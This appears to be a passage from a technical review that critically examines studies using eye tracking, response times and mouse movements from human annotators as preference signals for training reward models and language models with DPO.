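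Experiments that steer people's gaze suggest that looking influences choice, but only slightly. *A Meta-Analysis On the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2020) combined 18 articles and found that people chose the option the experimenters had steered their gaze towards 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Researchers can steer a choice by interrupting it. In *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, Le Pelley and Newell (2026) had 217 people choose between a guaranteed number of points and a 50 percent chance of a larger number. Once people had looked at one option for at least 750 ms and the other for at least 250 ms, the options vanished and a message appeared asking for a choice. In nearly nine out of ten trials, the last option they saw was therefore the one the researchers wanted to favour.

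People valued 100 certain points as much as a 50 percent chance of 283 points when they looked last at the certain option, and as much as a 50 percent chance of 266 when they looked last at the gamble. They had not looked at the favoured option for longer in total, so the effect seems to come from the last look. The effect was small, and the method deliberately led people towards pairs of options they found equally good.

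The arrangement of the options may matter more for annotators, because long chatbot responses often don't fit on one screen together. Caltech's *peripheral visual information affects choice* reports that people's tendency to choose what they look at was twice as strong when they could see only one option at a time.

### Reading chatbot responses

For the OASST-ETC study, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took 360 English prompts from OASST1, where volunteers had ranked the responses to each prompt. For each prompt, they chose the two responses furthest apart in the ranking. They divided the prompts into eight sets of 45 and gave each set to three people. Each person judged 30 of the 45 prompts and could skip those they did not know enough about. Participants read the two responses one after the other, on separate screens, and then said which they preferred.

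Participants spent longer per word on the rejected responses. Across 326 pairs, the average difference in TRT was a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences (d = 0.20). If the differences follow a bell curve, the rejected response took longer per word in about 58 percent of pairs. Rejected responses also had longer first fixations (d = 0.18) and more fixations per word (d = 0.17).

The effect on TRT was a little larger, at 0.26, in the 107 pairs that the paper calls unanimous. "Unanimous" seems to mean that all three people in a group had read the pair, whether or not they agreed about it. An average over three readers is less noisy, which could explain the larger effect. Skin conductance, which rises when people are aroused, was almost the same for chosen and rejected responses (3.06 and 3.05 microsiemens).

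"Chosen" and "rejected" here refer to the original volunteers' ranking, not to the eye-tracking participants' own choices. The participants agreed with that ranking only 58 percent of the time, and only 42 percent in one of the eight groups. So in about four cases out of ten, the participant preferred the "rejected" response.

This makes it unlikely that the extra reading time mainly reflects the readers' own preferences. Suppose people spent 60 ms more per word on the response they liked less. If the responses were then sorted by the volunteers' labels, the difference would shrink to 0.58 × 60 − 0.42 × 60, or about 10 ms. Readers' own preferences could explain the result only if their effect were about six times as large as the difference in the data.

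More likely, the rejected responses contained something, such as an awkward sentence or a doubtful claim, that slowed everyone down and also led the volunteers to rank them lower. This explanation fits the reading times that a model predicted from the text alone, which differed in the same direction, though less clearly. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues could have repeated the analysis with their own participants' choices, which they recorded, but they report only the analysis with the original labels.

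The chosen responses were also much longer. The paper gives an effect size of 3.37 for length, which isn't comparable to the 0.20. The researchers calculated it from the averages of 24 people, each taken over about 30 pairs, and averaging removes most of the variation between pairs. For single pairs the effect would be closer to 0.6, which would make the chosen response the longer one in about 73 percent of cases. By these rough estimates, picking the longer response would match the labels far more often than picking the one people read faster.

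The difference in length could produce the difference in reading time per word. Suppose people need 0.25 seconds per word, plus two seconds per response to find their place and look back before moving on. They would spend 22 seconds on an 80-word answer about introducing the dog to the cat slowly, and 12 seconds on a 40-word answer about feeding them together. That is 0.275 seconds per word for the long answer and 0.30 for the short one, even though they read both equally carefully. People may also skim more when a response is long.

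Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not adjust the comparison for response length. They note that long words take longer to read, but word length cannot explain the result, because the chosen responses had longer words.

### Choosing between AI images

Papadopoulos and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, between each person's gaze and that person's own decision. Participants saw a text prompt with two AI-generated images side by side. They pressed a key for the image they preferred, then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The 30 participants each judged 60 pairs, for a total of 1,800 choices, and took an average of 11 seconds per choice.

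The gaze cascade appeared here too. People divided their gaze about equally until roughly the last second, and when they pressed the key, they were looking at the chosen image about 80 percent of the time. The cascade looked much the same regardless of how confident they were.

A simple statistical model given only which image a person had looked at last predicted the choice correctly in 76 percent of cases, when tested on people whose data was not used to train it. Adding 22 other gaze features did not improve accuracy (75 percent). Without the location of the last fixation, the remaining features predicted the choice correctly in 68 percent of cases. The first image a person looked at did not help predict the choice.

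The data from Papadopoulos and colleagues do not establish that preference shows in gaze throughout the decision, although the researchers take the 68 percent as a sign that it does. They seem to have left out only the location of the last fixation, while the total viewing times still included the final second. People looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and the other for 2.13, a difference of 0.17 seconds. If the share of gaze on the chosen image climbs steadily from 50 to 80 percent in the last second, it averages 65 percent. That second alone could then produce a difference of as much as 0.30 seconds, more than the 0.17 seconds observed. The snack experiment is better evidence for an early effect, because Sepulveda and colleagues did remove the final looks.

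The more useful finding is that the best single predictor of a high-confidence choice was how often people switched between the two images. The last column below is the chance that the model ranks a randomly selected confident choice above a randomly selected uncertain one.

| Information used | Accuracy | Chance of correct ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switches between images | 66.1% | 0.70 |
| All gaze features | 62.4% | 0.67 |
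| Response time | 58.1% | 0.66 |
| None (always guess "uncertain") | 55.0% | 0.50 |

A person who takes longer has more time to switch, so the researchers also calculated switches per second. The rate was 0.38 for low confidence, 0.34 for medium and 0.31 for high, so the extra time alone doesn't explain why unsure people switch more. By the ranking measure, switching still has only a small advantage over response time, which can be recorded without an eye tracker.

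Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest giving uncertain choices less weight in training, leaving them out, or sending them for a second opinion. A developer could identify uncertain choices by asking annotators how sure they are, which takes one key press. The researchers themselves asked this to get the confidence ratings they were trying to predict, and NVIDIA's reward model improved when it used annotators' stated strength of preference. Gaze data would be worth collecting if it identified careless or unstable choices that annotators describe as confident. The image study can't show whether it does, because participants did not judge the same pair twice.

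### Why rejected text and chosen images both draw more gaze

People looked longer per word at rejected responses in one study and longer in total at chosen images in the other. These results may not conflict, because the studies differ in almost every important respect.

| | Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material | text | images |
| Presentation | one response at a time | both images at once |
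| Whose preference | the original volunteers' | the viewer's own |
| Measure | time per word | total time per image |
| What drew more gaze | rejected responses | chosen images |

The choice of measure alone may explain the reversal. In the dog and cat example, the 80-word answer took less time per word but ten seconds more in total. The chosen responses in the OASST-ETC study were much longer, so people very probably spent more total time on them. People also spent more total time on the chosen images, for which there is no time per word to measure.

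The link between gaze and choice also depends on how the outputs are presented. Someone who sees two images together can look at the preferred one just before pressing the key, and that final look accounts for much of the link. The people who read chatbot responses had already left both texts when they chose, so their reading times could not include such a look. Readers also have to work through text word by word, and a confusing sentence takes longer whether or not they like the response.

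### Gaze as a reward

A developer who wanted to use gaze as a reward would first have to decide whether longer viewing is good or bad. Rewarding total viewing time would favour long responses, as preference labels already tend to do, while rewarding more time per word would favour text that is hard to follow.

Rewarding less time per word fits the OASST-ETC result, but a policy could earn that reward by using short, familiar words and making claims that nobody stops to think about. Word length alone correlated with TRT at 0.43. A vet's precise term for a symptom or a surprising but true warning would lower the reward. An invented statistic would go unpenalized if it sounded plausible enough to read quickly.

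Papadopoulos and colleagues advise against training on gaze without labels for now. They predicted choices best from the last fixation, but the gaze cascade starts only about a second before the person gives the answer anyway by pressing a key.

The meaning of gaze also depends on the instructions. When Anthropic collected its harmlessness data, annotators had to pick the more harmful of two responses. If they behaved like the people choosing which snack to avoid, they looked longer at the response they thought was more harmful. A developer who reverses the labels from such a task to show which response is better would have to reverse the gaze data as well.

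## Response time as a measure of preference strength

Annotation software can measure how long an annotator takes to choose, without an eye tracker, by logging when a pair appears and when the annotator clicks. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. Someone who thinks the answer recommending a slow introduction of the dog and the cat is obviously better should pick it sooner than someone who finds the two answers about equally good. Response times might therefore indicate how strong a preference is, which a plain preference label does not record.

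### The drift-diffusion model

The standard theory linking choices to response times is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. The model of gaze and snack choices described earlier is a later variant. The basic version does not include gaze. In it, noisy evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better response at a rate v, the difference in value between the two responses, until it reaches an upper boundary for one response or a lower boundary for the other.

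Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, put the boundaries at plus and minus one half and give the noise a variance of 1 per unit of time. With these settings, the model predicts exactly the same choices as the Bradley-Terry model. To see why, let x be the evidence and p the chance that it ends at the upper boundary. The average of e^(−2vx) stays constant over time. It equals 1 at the start, when x is zero, so it must also equal 1 at the end:

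$$p\,e^{-v} + (1-p)\,e^{v} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}} = \sigma(v)$$

The mean time follows from a similar argument. The noise averages out to zero, so the average final evidence is v times the mean time. It is also p/2 − (1 − p)/2, which equals half of tanh(v/2). Therefore

$$E[T] = \frac{\tanh(v/2)}{2v}$$

If z is +1 when the annotator chooses the first response and −1 when they choose the second, the mean choice is 2p − 1, or tanh(v/2). Dividing it by the mean time leaves only the difference in value:

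$$\frac{E[z]}{E[T]} = 2v$$

| v | Chance of choosing the better response | Mean choice | Mean time | Mean choice ÷ mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.231 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.151 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 10 |

Between v = 3 and v = 5, the chance of choosing the better response rises only from 0.95 to 0.99, but the mean time falls by a third. Times can therefore separate strong preferences that choices barely distinguish. Choices separate weak preferences better than times do, because between v = 0 and v = 1 the chance of choosing the better response rises a lot while the mean time falls by only 8 percent.

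Individual response times are very noisy. At v = 3, their standard deviation is 0.11, about twice the gap between the mean times for v = 3 and v = 5, so one fast answer is weak evidence of a strong preference.

### Estimating scores from times

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns the last formula into a learning method. The program looks for a person's favourite option by showing them pairs of options for a limited total time. It divides the average choice for each pair by the average response time, then fits a linear regression that predicts this ratio from the options' features. Choices alone provide little information when a pair has an obvious winner. Close pairs are more informative, but people take longer to answer them, so fewer fit in the time limit.

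Li, Zhang and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, then simulated new answers from the fitted models. In all three, programs that used response times picked the wrong favourite less often than programs that did not. Because the simulated answers came from the drift-diffusion model, the result does not test whether real people follow it.

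The method also needs several answers to each pair in order to average them, and preference datasets often have only one. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, therefore train a model to predict the mean time t(X) for any pair X. Simply dividing by that prediction would be risky, because any error in it would carry over to the score. Their "orthogonal" loss corrects for this:

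$$\mathcal{L} = E\left[\big(Y - (T - t(X))\,\tilde r(X) - r(X)\,t(X)\big)^2\right]$$

Here Y is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the recorded time, r is the score difference to be learned, and r̃ is a rough first estimate of r from choices alone. Because the boundaries are at +1 and −1, the mean choice divided by the mean time equals r.

Suppose the true difference is 2 and the predicted time is 20 percent too low. Simple division gives 2.5. If the first estimate was 1.8, the orthogonal loss gives (2 − 0.2 × 1.8) / 0.8 = 2.05. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in the predicted time and the first estimate, so it is small when both are modest.

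Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the error of a choice-only method grows exponentially with preference strength, while the error of their method grows only polynomially. This is because the information in a choice depends on p(1 − p), which falls from 0.045 at v = 3 to 0.007 at v = 5.

All their response times were simulated. In one test with 2,000 pairs and widely spaced boundaries, the orthogonal loss halved the mean squared error of the estimated rewards, from 20.2 to 10.1. The reward lost by picking the wrong option fell by only 18 percent, because a better estimate of strength often leaves the ranking unchanged. They also used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of AI-generated images, but took the preferences from an existing reward model and the times from the drift-diffusion model. They sketch a version for DPO but don't test it.

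### Ranking by speed

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that, within a group of similar comparisons, faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. It groups comparisons, for example by annotator, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. The reward model then learns to give the faster choices larger score differences.

For a group of two, let s₁ be the score difference (chosen minus rejected) for the faster choice and s₂ the one for the slower choice. The probability of the observed ranking is

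$$P = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a score difference of zero, which always ranks last. Ranking it last pushes both real differences to be positive, so the model also learns which response the annotator chose. If the reward model gives the faster choice a difference of 2 and the slower one 0.8, the loss is 0.73. If the differences are swapped, the loss is 1.69. The Bradley-Terry loss would be 0.50 in both cases because it does not depend on response time. For a group of one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

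In simulations with only 50 training pairs, ResponseRank matched a Bradley-Terry model trained on all the data while using 61 to 83 percent of it. The gain depended on how the researchers generated the response times. Accuracy rose from 76.3 to 77.7 percent with times from the drift-diffusion model, and from 76.9 to 80.8 percent when the link between preference strength and response time was less noisy.

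Grouping the choices was essential because the simulated annotators worked at very different speeds. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked everyone's choices together, accuracy on the drift-diffusion data dropped to 69.9 percent, well below the accuracy without response times.

### Differences between people

Response times could also help when annotators disagree. Suppose three-quarters of annotators slightly prefer the slow introduction (v = 1) and a quarter strongly prefer the advice about feeding (v = −5). The average v is −0.5, which favours the feeding advice, but 55 percent of labels favour the slow introduction. Dividing the overall mean choice by the overall mean time (0.10 / 0.198) still favours the slow introduction, with an implied v of +0.25.

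*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each choice by its response time, using a formula that makes the weighted choices average out to the true mean v. With boundaries at plus and minus one half, a choice made after 0.05 units of time gets a weight of 8.0, one made after 0.15 gets 1.4, and one made after 0.25 gets 0.3. The method needs only one label per person and no record of who gave it.

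They tested it on real response times from 98 people who made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They aimed to recover the group's average preference from an anonymous sample. With 5,000 choices, the estimate that used response times had a cosine similarity to the target of about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. Choices alone left little room for improvement, and the preferences involved only two features, money and delay.

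The method also assumes that annotators who answer equally fast have equally strong preferences, which requires them all to have the same boundaries, that is, to be equally cautious. At v = 3, someone with boundaries at plus and minus 1 takes more than twice as long as someone with boundaries at plus and minus one half. If the ratio formula assumed the narrower boundaries for both, it would give the more cautious person a v of only 1.5. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for this in an appendix. Without these adjustments, hasty people would have more influence on the average than cautious people who care just as much.

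Sun and colleagues ask whether response times help a model adapt to people it has not seen. They give a transformer a few examples of a new person's choices and response times, and it predicts that person's next choice without further training.

| Accuracy on unseen people | Choices only | Choices and times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, small linear transformer | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| Simulated, GPT-2 | 69.4% | 87.5% |
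| Real food choices, GPT-2, 4 examples | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| Real food choices, GPT-2, 16 examples | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The real response times came from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, and a gain of seven points is encouraging. But the "unseen person" was a small group of participants treated as having the same preferences. The method averages choices and response times across such a group, which a developer who wants to adapt to one new user cannot do.

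Sun and colleagues also claim that a model cannot adapt to unseen people from their choices alone, but their proof covers only a transformer with a single linear layer. Under their assumptions, logistic regression on enough choices would recover a new person's preferences, so response times mainly make the task easier.

### When reading takes most of the time

A person can recognise two snacks at a glance, but an annotator has to read two responses before comparing them. If one unit of time in the model is 20 seconds, deciding takes about 3 seconds at v = 3 and 2 seconds at v = 5. If the two answers about the dog and the cat have 120 words in total and the annotator reads four words a second, reading takes 30 seconds. The recorded times are then 33 and 32 seconds, and four extra words in the v = 5 case would cancel out the difference.

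Dividing the mean choice by these recorded times makes the stronger preference look only 13 percent stronger than the weaker one, when it is really 67 percent stronger. Most of that 13 percent comes from the difference in mean choice. Preferences also look weaker for longer pairs, because doubling the reading time roughly halves the apparent strength.

Non-decision time is the time a person spends on anything other than deciding. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that not knowing it did little harm, but they assumed that it was the same for every pair a person saw. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that it may depend on the text, and argue that errors in it have only a second-order effect on their loss. This does not hold if non-decision time remains in the recorded times, because the model that predicts mean times learns to include it. If a person spent only 3 of 33 recorded seconds deciding,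 the estimated score difference would be about a tenth of its true size.

An interruption can distort a strength estimate based on mean response time. If an annotator judges the same pair ten times, taking 30 seconds each for nine judgments and ten minutes for the other because of a phone call, the mean rises to 87 seconds and the estimated strength falls by about two-thirds. With ResponseRank, the interruption would only move that choice to last place in its group.

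| Method | Source of the times | Treatment of reading time | Treatment of differences between people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | simulated from models fitted to real people | subtracts a constant | learns about one person at a time |
| Sawarni and colleagues | simulated | subtracts a known delay | assumes one shared reward function |
| ResponseRank | simulated, and real annotators | compares pairs of similar length | compares each annotator only with themselves |
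| Sun and colleagues | simulated, and real food choices | none | averages over people with the same preferences |
| Echenique and colleagues | simulated, and real money choices | an extension in the appendix | allows different preferences but assumes equal caution |

Only Kaufmann and colleagues used response times from people judging chatbot responses. They trained reward models on MultiPref, which records how long each annotation took. They grouped the choices by annotator and by eight ranges of text length, then ranked choices within each group by response time, two at a time. For comparison, they also trained models using random rankings, annotators' stated strength of preference, and agreement among the four people who judged each pair of responses. The scores below are averages over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark NVIDIA used.

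| Measure of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
| --- | --- |
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random ranking | 47.7 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 |
| Agreement between annotators | 55.6 |

Rankings based on response times were no better than random ones, and both did worse than ignoring preference strength. On held-out MultiPref pairs, response times scored 72.4 percent and random rankings 72.2, both slightly above Bradley-Terry's 70.9, so the times again added almost nothing. The method can work on this data, because using agreement between annotators as the measure of strength improved the score by three points. But measuring agreement is much more expensive than recording response times, because several people have to judge every pair.

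Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the recorded times were misleading because they included the time annotators spent rating several qualities and justifying their choices. Someone with a strong opinion may well write a longer justification. Reading time could explain the failure equally well. Pairs in the same length range can still differ by many words, and grouping by annotator does not account for a programmer who judges code quickly and medical advice slowly. A fairer test would time the choice separately, starting when the annotator finishes reading, although many people probably decide before then.

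Even accurately measured response times cannot distinguish an annotator who spots an invented statistic at once from one who clicks without reading. Both are fast, and ResponseRank would treat both choices as strong preferences. Showing some pairs twice would help, since careless clicks and real indifference should both produce inconsistent choices, but only careless clicks should be fast. In the image study described earlier, response time was also a slightly weaker sign of confidence than gaze switching. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' attention varies too much for their response times to be reliable, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out answers from inattentive workers.

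## Training on recorded gaze and mouse movements

A recording of someone's gaze or mouse movements shows what they did throughout a comparison, whereas a response time shows only how long they took. Some researchers use these recordings to determine which of two texts counts as preferred when training a model. Others keep the usual labels and use gaze to adjust how strongly the model learns from each example.

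### Labels from signals recorded during reading

Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues (2024) made the first attempt, in *The Pupil Becomes the Master*. They used eye-tracking data to build preference pairs, then trained a language model on them with DPO to write text with a particular sentiment. They concluded that gaze can be a valuable signal for this task.

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, tried a similar task with EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Using recordings of 12 people reading 400 sentences from movie reviews, they paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones and trained a Llama model to pick the positive one. The model was right 79.3 percent of the time from the text alone and 82.9 percent with the EEG data. When random numbers replaced the EEG data, accuracy fell to 75.4 percent, so the recordings contained useful information.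 A GPT-2 model trained on the resulting pairs wrote about as positively as one trained on human ratings.

In this study, "preferred" meant more positive according to an existing sentiment dataset, so a reader who disliked a gushing review would still count as preferring it. The readers were also trying to work out the sentiment of each sentence, unlike people reading advice about a dog and a cat.

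### An extra term in the DPO loss

Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, kept the labels and added gaze to the loss. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to recognise grammatical sentences, using 153 pairs from CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled as acceptable or unacceptable. Each participant read one sentence from each pair, and the researchers used recordings from 38 people. Their loss is

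$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\cos(h_c, h_r)\,\lVert g_c - g_r\rVert$$

Here h_c and h_r are the model's internal representations of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. The lists g_c and g_r contain gaze measures for the two sentences, such as reading time and the number of backward jumps. The last factor is the distance between these lists, and α sets the strength of the whole term.

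Suppose the cosine is 0.9 and α is 0.1. If people read the two sentences very differently, with a gaze distance of 2, the term adds 0.18 to the loss. If the distance is 0.5, it adds 0.045. The model can reduce the term only by moving its two representations apart, so the gaze distance determines how strongly training pushes each pair apart. The distance is the same whether people slowed down on the ungrammatical sentence or the grammatical one.

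The scores below are Matthews correlations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Out-of-domain sentences differ more from the training data than in-domain sentences do.

| Training | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original Mistral) | 0.473 | 0.428 |
| DPO | 0.460 | 0.406 |
| DPO with the cosine but no gaze | 0.471 | 0.452 |
| DPO with human gaze | 0.510 | 0.502 |
| DPO with human gaze, averaged over readers | 0.490 | 0.455 |
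| The same, without measures of duration | 0.472 | 0.436 |
| The same, plus generated gaze for 30 more pairs | 0.471 | 0.446 |

Human gaze gave the best scores, while generated gaze added almost nothing. The generator predicted where people would look but not for how long, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows. Both scores are close to the score without gaze.

The gain from human gaze may come partly from a stronger penalty. Averaging over readers lowered the scores, even though it should make the measures less noisy. Averaging also shrinks the gaze distances, because differences between individual readers cancel out, and smaller distances weaken the penalty. Removing gaze from the loss probably changed the penalty's strength too. Bondar and colleagues tried only two values of α, 0.05 and 0.10. They did not test shuffling the gaze distances among the sentence pairs, which would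 remove the information about each pair but keep the penalty equally strong.

### Extra weight for the code people look at

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EYEMULATOR*, used gaze to decide which parts of a program a model should learn most from. They took recordings of 27 programmers reading and writing Java and calculated how often people looked at each type of code, such as loops or variable declarations. Each token (a word or fragment of code) then receives a weight:

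$$w = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{1}{\log(f+2)} + \frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

The second term gives more weight to rare code, where f is the code's frequency. In the third term, n is the number of tokens of that type in the recordings and c is the number of those that readers fixated on. For loops, the third term is about 0.62. With a base weight of 1 and a frequency of 98, a loop token would have a weight of 1.84, so an error on it would count 84 percent more than usual. The method also generates plausible reading paths through code that nobody read, and trains the model to favour the tokens on those paths.

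The weighted models beat ordinarily trained ones in all 36 combinations of six models, three tasks and two amounts of data. But Zhang and colleagues selected the training recipe and the best run for each combination, which makes this result much less impressive. Their "exact match" score also accepts any output that contains the right answer or is part of it, so a single closing bracket could pass.

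A test with random weights suggests that gaze explains only part of the benefit. On code completion, a Llama model scored 81.9 with ordinary training, 84.4 with random weights and 85.1 with gaze weights, so random weights produced about three-quarters of the gain. But on code translation, a DeepSeek model scored 65.7 with gaze weights and only 52.4 with random ones. Those runs seem to come from an earlier round of experiments, though, and in the final round the same model scored 66.9 without gaze. The two rounds may have counted matches differently.

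### Showing a model where people looked

A larger experiment with images used better controls. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about charts, counted objects and searched crowded pictures while an eye tracker recorded them, in 7,109 trials. A large model received each image, the question and the person's fixations, and wrote a solution in which every step pointed to a place in the image. The researchers discarded faulty solutions, trained a smaller model to imitate the rest, then improved it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

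| How the solutions used gaze | Accuracy after imitation | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Similarity to human gaze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Fixations as an optional guide | 65.3% | 68.8% | 1.15 |
| A step for every fixation | 55.9% | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| A step for every fixation, taken from other trials | 55.8% | not tested | not tested |

The similarity scores, taken after reinforcement learning, measure how well the places a model points to predict where people looked. Using one group of people's gaze to predict another's gives a score of 1.97.

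Training with gaze made the final model look at places closer to where people look, but did not make it more accurate. Forcing the model to account for every fixation hurt its accuracy equally whether the fixations came from the right image or from another one. People look at things repeatedly because they forget them or see them poorly from a distance, and Sarch and colleagues point out that a model does not have these limitations. Using gaze as an optional guide did make the model's statements match the places it pointed to more reliably.

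### Predicting which response a person chose

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, by Haw-Shiuan Chang and colleagues, recorded people comparing chatbot responses, which none of the experiments above did. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, picked Wikipedia topics and asked at least three questions about each. For about half of the data, two models answered side by side and the worker said which response was better. The website logged the mouse position and used a webcam to estimate the worker's gaze, both ten times a second.

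The researchers recruited 83 workers and removed 24 after checking their recordings and written summaries. The resulting dataset, IFLLM, has 1,336 samples from the remaining 59 workers, and 695 of those samples are comparisons of two responses.

Some workers read steadily to the end, some kept jumping back, and some barely read the response. On long responses the mouse followed the gaze closely, because workers had to move the mouse to the text to scroll, but on short ones the two were only weakly related. The instructions also encouraged workers to move the mouse wherever they were looking. Ordinary users have no reason to do that, so their mouse movements may be less informative.

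Chang and colleagues turned each recording into features, such as how far into a response the worker read and how long they spent on it. They gave these features and the lengths of the question and responses to a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forest predicted which response the worker had chosen.

| Information used | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Text only, with a language model | 55.5% |
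| All gaze and mouse features | 60.7% |
| Selected features, without mouse | 60.9% |
| Selected features, without gaze | 62.7% |
| Selected features, gaze and mouse | 64.2% |

The text of the responses predicted the workers' choices poorly, partly because the responses came from strong models and the workers did not know the topics well, so few errors were obvious to them. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the choices correctly only 53 percent of the time. The further someone read into a response, the more likely they were to prefer it. The paper explains that people tend to finish what they like, but they may also stop reading one response once the other has answered their question.

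### How much of the gain is real

The 64 percent figure is probably too high. Chang and colleagues first trained a forest on all the data and kept the 50 features it found most useful. They then ran cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on four-fifths of the choices and tests it on the rest, so the test choices had already helped to pick the features. The full list contains well over a hundred features, and some of them will correlate with the 695 choices by chance. The paper does not correct for this, but it also reports an accuracy of 60.7 percent with all the features, which avoids the problem.

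By that measure, behaviour adds about five points instead of nine. With 695 choices, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly two points, so even the smaller gain is uncertain. The comparison also changes both the type of classifier and the information it receives. When the researchers gave the selected features to the language model that had scored 55.5 percent, it reached 59.0 percent.

Another concern is that 27 workers completed 80 percent of the tasks. A classifier could learn that one frequent worker rests the mouse on the response they are about to choose, then recognise the same habit in the test data. Chang and colleagues added an input to the forest identifying which of the five most active workers had made each choice, and this did not help. That makes a simple personal bias, such as usually choosing the response on the left, a less likely explanation, but it does not rule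 out personal mouse habits. Testing on workers whose data the classifier had never seen, as in the image study described earlier, would rule them out, but the paper reports no such test.

Mouse movements may also reveal the choice directly. The rating questions were below the responses, so a worker who had already decided might move the mouse over a response on the way to the answer button. The researchers estimated when each worker was answering or typing, and calculated versions of many features that exclude those periods. But they also kept versions that include those periods, and did not report the classifier's accuracy without those versions. Even if the periods were excluded perfectly, some behaviour from after the decision would remain, since people tend to look at the option they are about to choose. A classifier that detects this behaviour could save users from having to click an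 answer, but it would not show why they preferred the response.

### Training on the predicted choices

Chang and colleagues then used the predicted choices to train eight language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the responses in the dataset, then trained it with DPO on pairs labeled by one of the classifiers. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers to 300 new questions on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after DPO. The gains below are averaged over the eight models and have standard errors of about 0.05.

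| Source of the labels | Gain from DPO |
| --- | --- |
| Workers' own choices | 0.11 |
| Text only | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 0.11 |
| Gaze and mouse | 0.19 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 0.35 |

The paper's abstract reports an accuracy of 64 percent and a near-tripling of the gain from DPO, but these figures come from different classifiers. The most accurate classifier used both gaze and mouse movements and gave a gain of 0.19. Removing gaze lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points but nearly doubled the gain, so small differences in accuracy did not reliably predict which labels would train a better model. Chang and colleagues suspect that the classifier with gaze had learned from noise in the webcam data.

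The mouse classifier agreed with the workers' choices only 63 percent of the time, yet, oddly, training on its predictions produced three times the gain of training on the choices themselves. One reason could be that the researchers used a different loss function for each kind of label. For predicted choices, they used a variant of DPO called rDPO, which they say puts more emphasis on confident predictions. The workers' choices had no confidence scores, so the researchers used ordinary DPO for those. They attribute the weaker result to the missing scores, but they did not test both kinds of label with the same loss. The paper therefore provides no good evidence that tracking mouse movements works better than asking people what they prefer.

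Another possible reason is that GPT-4.1 mini decided which answers were better, and its choices may differ from the workers'. A model that learned exactly what the workers liked could then get a lower score.

The comparison between mouse and text labels is fairer because both were used with rDPO. The gap of 0.22 is about three times its standard error. Longer answers don't explain it, since the mouse-trained models wrote shorter answers than they did before DPO. But all eight models learned from the same few hundred predicted choices, so a lucky set of predictions would have helped them all.

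A small human evaluation gave similar results. Workers compared the answers that one of the models, Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 30 questions before and after DPO, and looked up facts online. They preferred the version trained on gaze and mouse labels 50 percent of the time and the version from before DPO 37 percent of the time. For the version trained on text labels, the figures were 29 and 48 percent. The evaluation did not include the mouse-only version, which had the best automatic score.

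### A recording for every new response

Unlike an ordinary reward model, IFLLM's classifier needs a recording of a person reading each response. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to show new responses to users in every round of training. The other methods either need gaze only to prepare the training data or don't need it at all.

| Method | What the recording determines | Must someone read each new training text? |
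| --- | --- | --- |
| Harada and Oseki | which text counts as preferred | yes |
| Bondar and colleagues | how hard to separate two sentences | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | the weight of each type of code | no |
| Sarch and colleagues | where the steps of a solution point | yes, but not during reinforcement learning |
| Chang and colleagues | which response counts as preferred | yes |

A developer could use predicted choices to train an ordinary reward model, which would then work from text alone, but this would take a lot of data. If a classifier is right 64 percent of the time and its errors are random, the predicted labels shrink the majority's lead to 28 percent of its true size (0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28). The number of labels needed to detect a small lead is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so about 13 predicted labels contain as much information as one real label. At 60.7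 percent accuracy, the figure is about 22.

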